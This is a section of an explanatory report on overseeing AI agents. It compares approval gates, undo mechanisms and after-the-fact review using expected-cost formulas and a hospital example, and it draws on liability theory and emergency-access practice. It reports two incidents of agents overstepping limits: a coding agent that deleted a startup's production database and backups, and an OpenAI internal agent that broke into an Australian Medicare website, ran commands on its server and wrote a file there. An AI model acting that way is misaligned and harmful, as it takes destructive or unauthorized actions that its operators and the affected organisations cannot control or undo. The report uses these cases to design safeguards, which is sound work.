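### Acting first and validating later

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for letting agents act first and having people check the results afterwards, which they called "post-facto validation". At the time, people usually checked a model's code or commands before running them. Patil and colleagues argued that code is hard to understand and that people can often judge its results more easily.

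GoEX, software that executes actions a model proposes, has two safeguards against the risk of running them unchecked. One is undo. For a call to an outside service, either a developer or a model writes a second call that reverses the first, and GoEX records whether it worked. For files, GoEX uses version control. For databases, the user can choose between two methods. In one, a model writes a reversing command, which GoEX tests on a small made-up database. In the other, the database holds the change open until the user accepts it, which guarantees a clean reversal but may keep other users waiting.

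The second safeguard, "damage confinement", is for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email. The user might let the model read her email but not send any. This standing rule is a permission gate, so GoEX relies on a gate where undo is impossible. Holding a database change open also resembles a gate, because the change becomes permanent only when the user accepts it, but she sees the result before she decides.

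Patil and colleagues admit that their advocacy is "somewhat philosophical" and that it may sometimes be better to check the process, for instance when someone produces an audit report.

Later systems developed the undo half of the idea. According to Kang and colleagues, SagaLLM plans compensating actions when it sets up a task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS has an "undo agent" that keeps a list of executed actions so it can reverse them. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together and lets the agent keep information from the failed attempt.

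These systems work best on changes made inside a computer. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that software can always roll back an agent's own context, but only some of its effects on the outside world. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback, and that ways to undo external effects such as payments were even rarer.

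### When undo fails

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, whoever wants to undo the action must already be able to write the state back without help, and outsiders must not have seen the change or acted on it. A backup of a patient's record therefore doesn't help if the agent has emailed the record to a supplier.

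They labelled 536 tools. Of these, 203 do more than read, and they marked 115 of those 203 as irreversible. The labels are rough drafts made with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, also with AI assistance, only 75 of Sufi's ratings matched the draft, and 67 were stricter than it.

Even a successful undo can erase correct changes made after the mistake. Suppose the hospital has 50 boxes of gloves and the agent wrongly changes the record to 500. An hour later, a nurse takes 20 boxes, and the record falls to 480. If a technician restores the morning's record, it will show 50 boxes, although only 30 are left. He should instead subtract the 450 boxes that the agent added to the record. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in tests with files and databases, where restoring a saved copy erased changes that somebody else had made since.

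Backups can also be lost along with the original. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The backups were on the same storage volume, and one call erased everything with no confirmation step, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that the cloud provider, Railway, later recovered the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. By then, PocketOS had been through a 30-hour outage, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

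It would help if services told their users in advance what they can undo. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that every call return an "undo context", which states any time limit and how to start the reversal. If one call triggers several others, the earliest deadline could apply to all of them. The hospital would then know how soon it must check each action.

### Comparing the expected losses

To choose between a gate and a later check, the hospital can compare what each would cost per action. As before, p is the chance that an action is harmful and H the loss, here if nobody repairs it. Let d be the chance that somebody detects a harmful action in time, and U the cost of one that they do detect in time, including the reversal. With monitoring cost m, checking afterwards costs

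**p × (d × U + (1 − d) × H) + m.**

A gate with catch rate q costs

**p × (1 − q) × H + c + (1 − p) × r × B,**

where c is the cost of asking, r the wrongful refusal rate and B the benefit of a good action, as in the earlier formula for when to ask.

Suppose the hospital also wants to let the agent correct stock records. One correction in 50 is wrong, and a wrong one costs $500 if nobody notices, because the hospital then has to place a rush order. Every night, staff scan the shelves at a cost of 5 cents per correction. They find 95 percent of the mistakes before the next order, and each one takes $10 of staff time to fix. Checking afterwards then costs

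0.02 × (0.95 × $10 + 0.05 × $500) + $0.05 = $0.74.

Asking someone to approve each correction costs $1 for her time. A good correction is worth $5.

| Way of checking stock corrections | Expected cost per correction |
|---|---|
| Nightly scan | $0.74 |
| Approver who catches 13.6% and wrongly refuses 2% | $9.74 |
| Approver who catches 75.8% and wrongly refuses 14.2% | $4.12 |
| Approver who never makes a mistake | $1.00 |

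The scan costs less than even a perfect approver. Its advantage over real approvers depends on how many mistakes it finds in time. If it found fewer than about 61 percent of mistakes in time, the approver who catches 75.8 percent would be the better choice.

The two methods are easier to compare if the hospital converts the later check into an equivalent catch rate:

**d × (H − U) ÷ H.**

For the stock records, an approver would have to catch about 93 percent of wrong corrections (0.95 × $490 ÷ $500) to prevent as much loss as checks afterwards.

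Now suppose the agent could change medication orders without approval, and a pharmacist reviewed the changes the next morning. Here the hospital counts losses in unsafe drugs that reach patients, not in dollars. At the earlier rate of one unsafe substitute in 100, 10,000 proposals include 100 unsafe ones. The pharmacist might find 95 of them, but if nurses give each drug within the hour, she finds none in time, so d is zero and all 100 reach a patient. She can't undo those doses, but her review is still useful because she can correct the record, stop a second dose and tell the ward whom to treat.

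Out of 100 unsafe changes, a doctor who has to approve each change and catches 90 percent of the unsafe ones would let 10 through. Even an approver who catches only 13.6 percent would stop about 14, while a review the next morning can't stop any of them. The pharmacist could do much better by reviewing each order before the nurse gives the drug, but her review would then be a gate rather than a check afterwards.

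The medication gate can also harm patients by delaying safe substitutions. If the doctor wrongly refuses 14.2 percent of the safe substitutes, about 1,400 patients have to wait for another decision. The gate prevents 90 unsafe changes, so it would do more harm than good if more than about 6 percent of those delays hurt a patient as badly as an unsafe drug would. The hospital's specification therefore includes an on-call doctor and a phone call to the ward.

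### The cost of finding out late

On June 18, 2026 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent, whose task was to research medical spending, was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It got the server to carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It then read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server.

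By August 12, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, the company began the review partly because its systems had gained unauthorized access in July to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On September 10, OpenAI emailed the Medicare agency at an address for security tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15.

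OpenAI took about 54 days to find and document the breach and 29 more to report it, and the agency took another five to confirm it. For nearly all of that time, the people who could fix the website didn't know anything was wrong. Their own monitoring hadn't caught the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

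OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, so the direct harm may have been small. If the agent had copied such records, a notice in September could not have made them private again.

To prevent this, a gate would have had to check the agent's requests as well as the website's address, for example by allowing only the searches that the page offers. The website was public and relevant to the task, so a rule that checked only the address would have let the agent visit it.

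Detecting an incident helps the hospital only if someone who can act on it hears in time. OpenAI's discovery in August didn't help the Australian agency until September. The hospital should therefore have its software suppliers agree to report incidents within a fixed number of hours, by phoning a person on duty instead of emailing a shared inbox.

### Whether the threat of paying is enough

The Australian agency learned who had broken in because OpenAI told it. Someone who never finds out who harmed them can't sue, which is one reason liability may not make companies careful enough. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) compares liability with safety rules that an authority sets in advance. The choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run.

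Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) works out the first three factors mathematically. A company spends x on care, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as it spends more. The best level of care for society is the one that minimizes

**x + p(x) × H.**

But a company that fears only lawsuits minimizes

**x + p(x) × t × min(H, A),**

where t is the chance that someone sues after an accident and A is the value of the company's assets. The last term is the smaller of the harm and the assets, because the company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a small company runs the hospital's agent. An accident could cause $5 million of harm, the company has $1 million, and there is a 50 percent chance that the victims trace the harm and sue. The company then expects an accident to cost it $500,000, so it takes only as much care as if the harm were a tenth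 of its real size.

Safety rules don't have this weakness, because they apply whether or not anyone sues. But in Shavell's model, the regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company is and has to set one standard for all of them. The standard suits the average company, so it is too strict for safe companies and too lax for dangerous ones.

Shavell concludes that it is usually best to use both rules and liability. The required standard can then be lower than if rules were used alone, because the threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies do more than the rules demand. Rules alone are enough if the threat of lawsuits is too weak to add anything. Liability alone is best if companies know the risks they create, are always sued for the harm they cause and can pay in full.

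The model is about companies and regulators, but a permission gate has a similar strength and weakness. A gate works even if nobody could find or sue the person responsible, which is why the hospital needs one against forgers. But the hospital's $10,000 limit treats most suppliers alike, even though some are much riskier than others. Liability may be enough when a glove supplier delivers too few boxes, since the hospital will notice, knows whom to blame and can get its money back. It may not be enough when a patient's record leaks, because the patient may never learn which company's agent was responsible.

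Courts also make mistakes, and Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that unpredictable lawsuits can discourage useful activity. They would therefore exempt a company that meets a safety standard from liability in some situations and only reduce its penalty in others. If the standard required only human approval, a company could get this protection with an approval screen that nobody reads. It would be safer to require that the approval process catch a minimum share of harmful actions in tests.

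### Emergency access in hospitals

Hospitals already let staff act first and explain later when a patient could die waiting. For example, "break-the-glass" access lets an emergency doctor skip the usual authorization and open the record of an unconscious patient she has never treated. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes three conditions: the clinician must give a reason, the system logs the access automatically, and someone reviews it afterwards. US rules require hospitals to have an emergency access procedure (eCFR, *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*) and to review their audit logs regularly (Bricker Graydon, *HIPAA Security Regulations*).

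Emergency access can become the normal route. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital record system and found that staff used emergency access too often for it to count as an exception. The log was so large, and the reasons staff gave were so uninformative, that nobody could realistically audit it for misuse. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a study from Norway in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorizing themselves, and about 45 percent of the system's users had done this.

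Automated medicine cabinets have a similar problem. Nurses can use an override to take out a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, found that staff often do this when nothing is urgent. Queues at the cabinet and confusion about the rules may contribute.

The purchasing agent's hospital could allow an override only when a patient needs a substitute drug at night and no pharmacist answers. The prescribing doctor may then release a single dose on her own approval, but she has to name the patient and describe the emergency. The automatic refusal for allergies and dangerous interactions still applies, and a pharmacist must review the order before the second dose is due. The agent can't trigger the override, because otherwise someone could bypass the gate by forging a message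 that claims an emergency.

The hospital should also count the overrides. If doctors use several a week, the hospital probably has too few pharmacists on duty at night. Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons in the log described needs that the normal access rules should have covered.

A change of bank details needs no override. It can wait, and forgers often claim that a payment is urgent.

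### Rules for combining the two

Programmers already combine limits set in advance, live supervision and later review. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied adjusted their oversight to the risk and importance of the task, but also to how much time they had. An institution can decide on the mix beforehand, so that a busy afternoon doesn't weaken it:

1. If staff can undo an action cheaply and completely, let the agent act and check afterwards. Schedule the check before anything else relies on the result. For the stock records, this means scanning the shelves before the agent places the next order.
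2. If nobody can undo the action, use a gate. This covers giving a drug and sending out patient data. The hospital also needs a gate wherever the law requires a person to decide first, even if a later check would be cheaper.
3. If a short delay would make the action reversible, delay its effect, as Railway does with deletions. The hospital could collect the day's payments and release them at five o'clock, so that staff can still cancel one at four. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent's work on data, where results spread to other systems only after validation.
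4. If neither method is good enough alone, use both.
5. Test reversals as well as gates. Somebody should restore a backup every few months, and the agent should not be able to delete the backups or edit the log.
6. Use what the later checks find to change the gate. If the nightly scan starts to miss mistakes, corrections to stock records need approval. If a year of audits finds no harm in some kind of small payment, the hospital can raise its limit.

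A $10,000 payment is a case for the fourth rule. With the earlier figures of one harmful payment in 200 and a 13.6 percent catch rate, the expected loss that remains is $43.20, more than twice the hospital's $20 ceiling. Suppose that a same-day comparison with the delivery records finds 70 percent of the harmful payments she missed, and that the bank can then recover 80 percent of the money. The remaining loss is

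**p × (1 − q) × (d × U + (1 − d) × H),**

or 0.005 × 0.864 × (0.7 × $2,000 + 0.3 × $10,000), which is about $19. The payment now passes, though only while the bank can still get the money back. If a forger empties the account within an hour, the comparison has to run within that hour, or the hospital needs a better gate.
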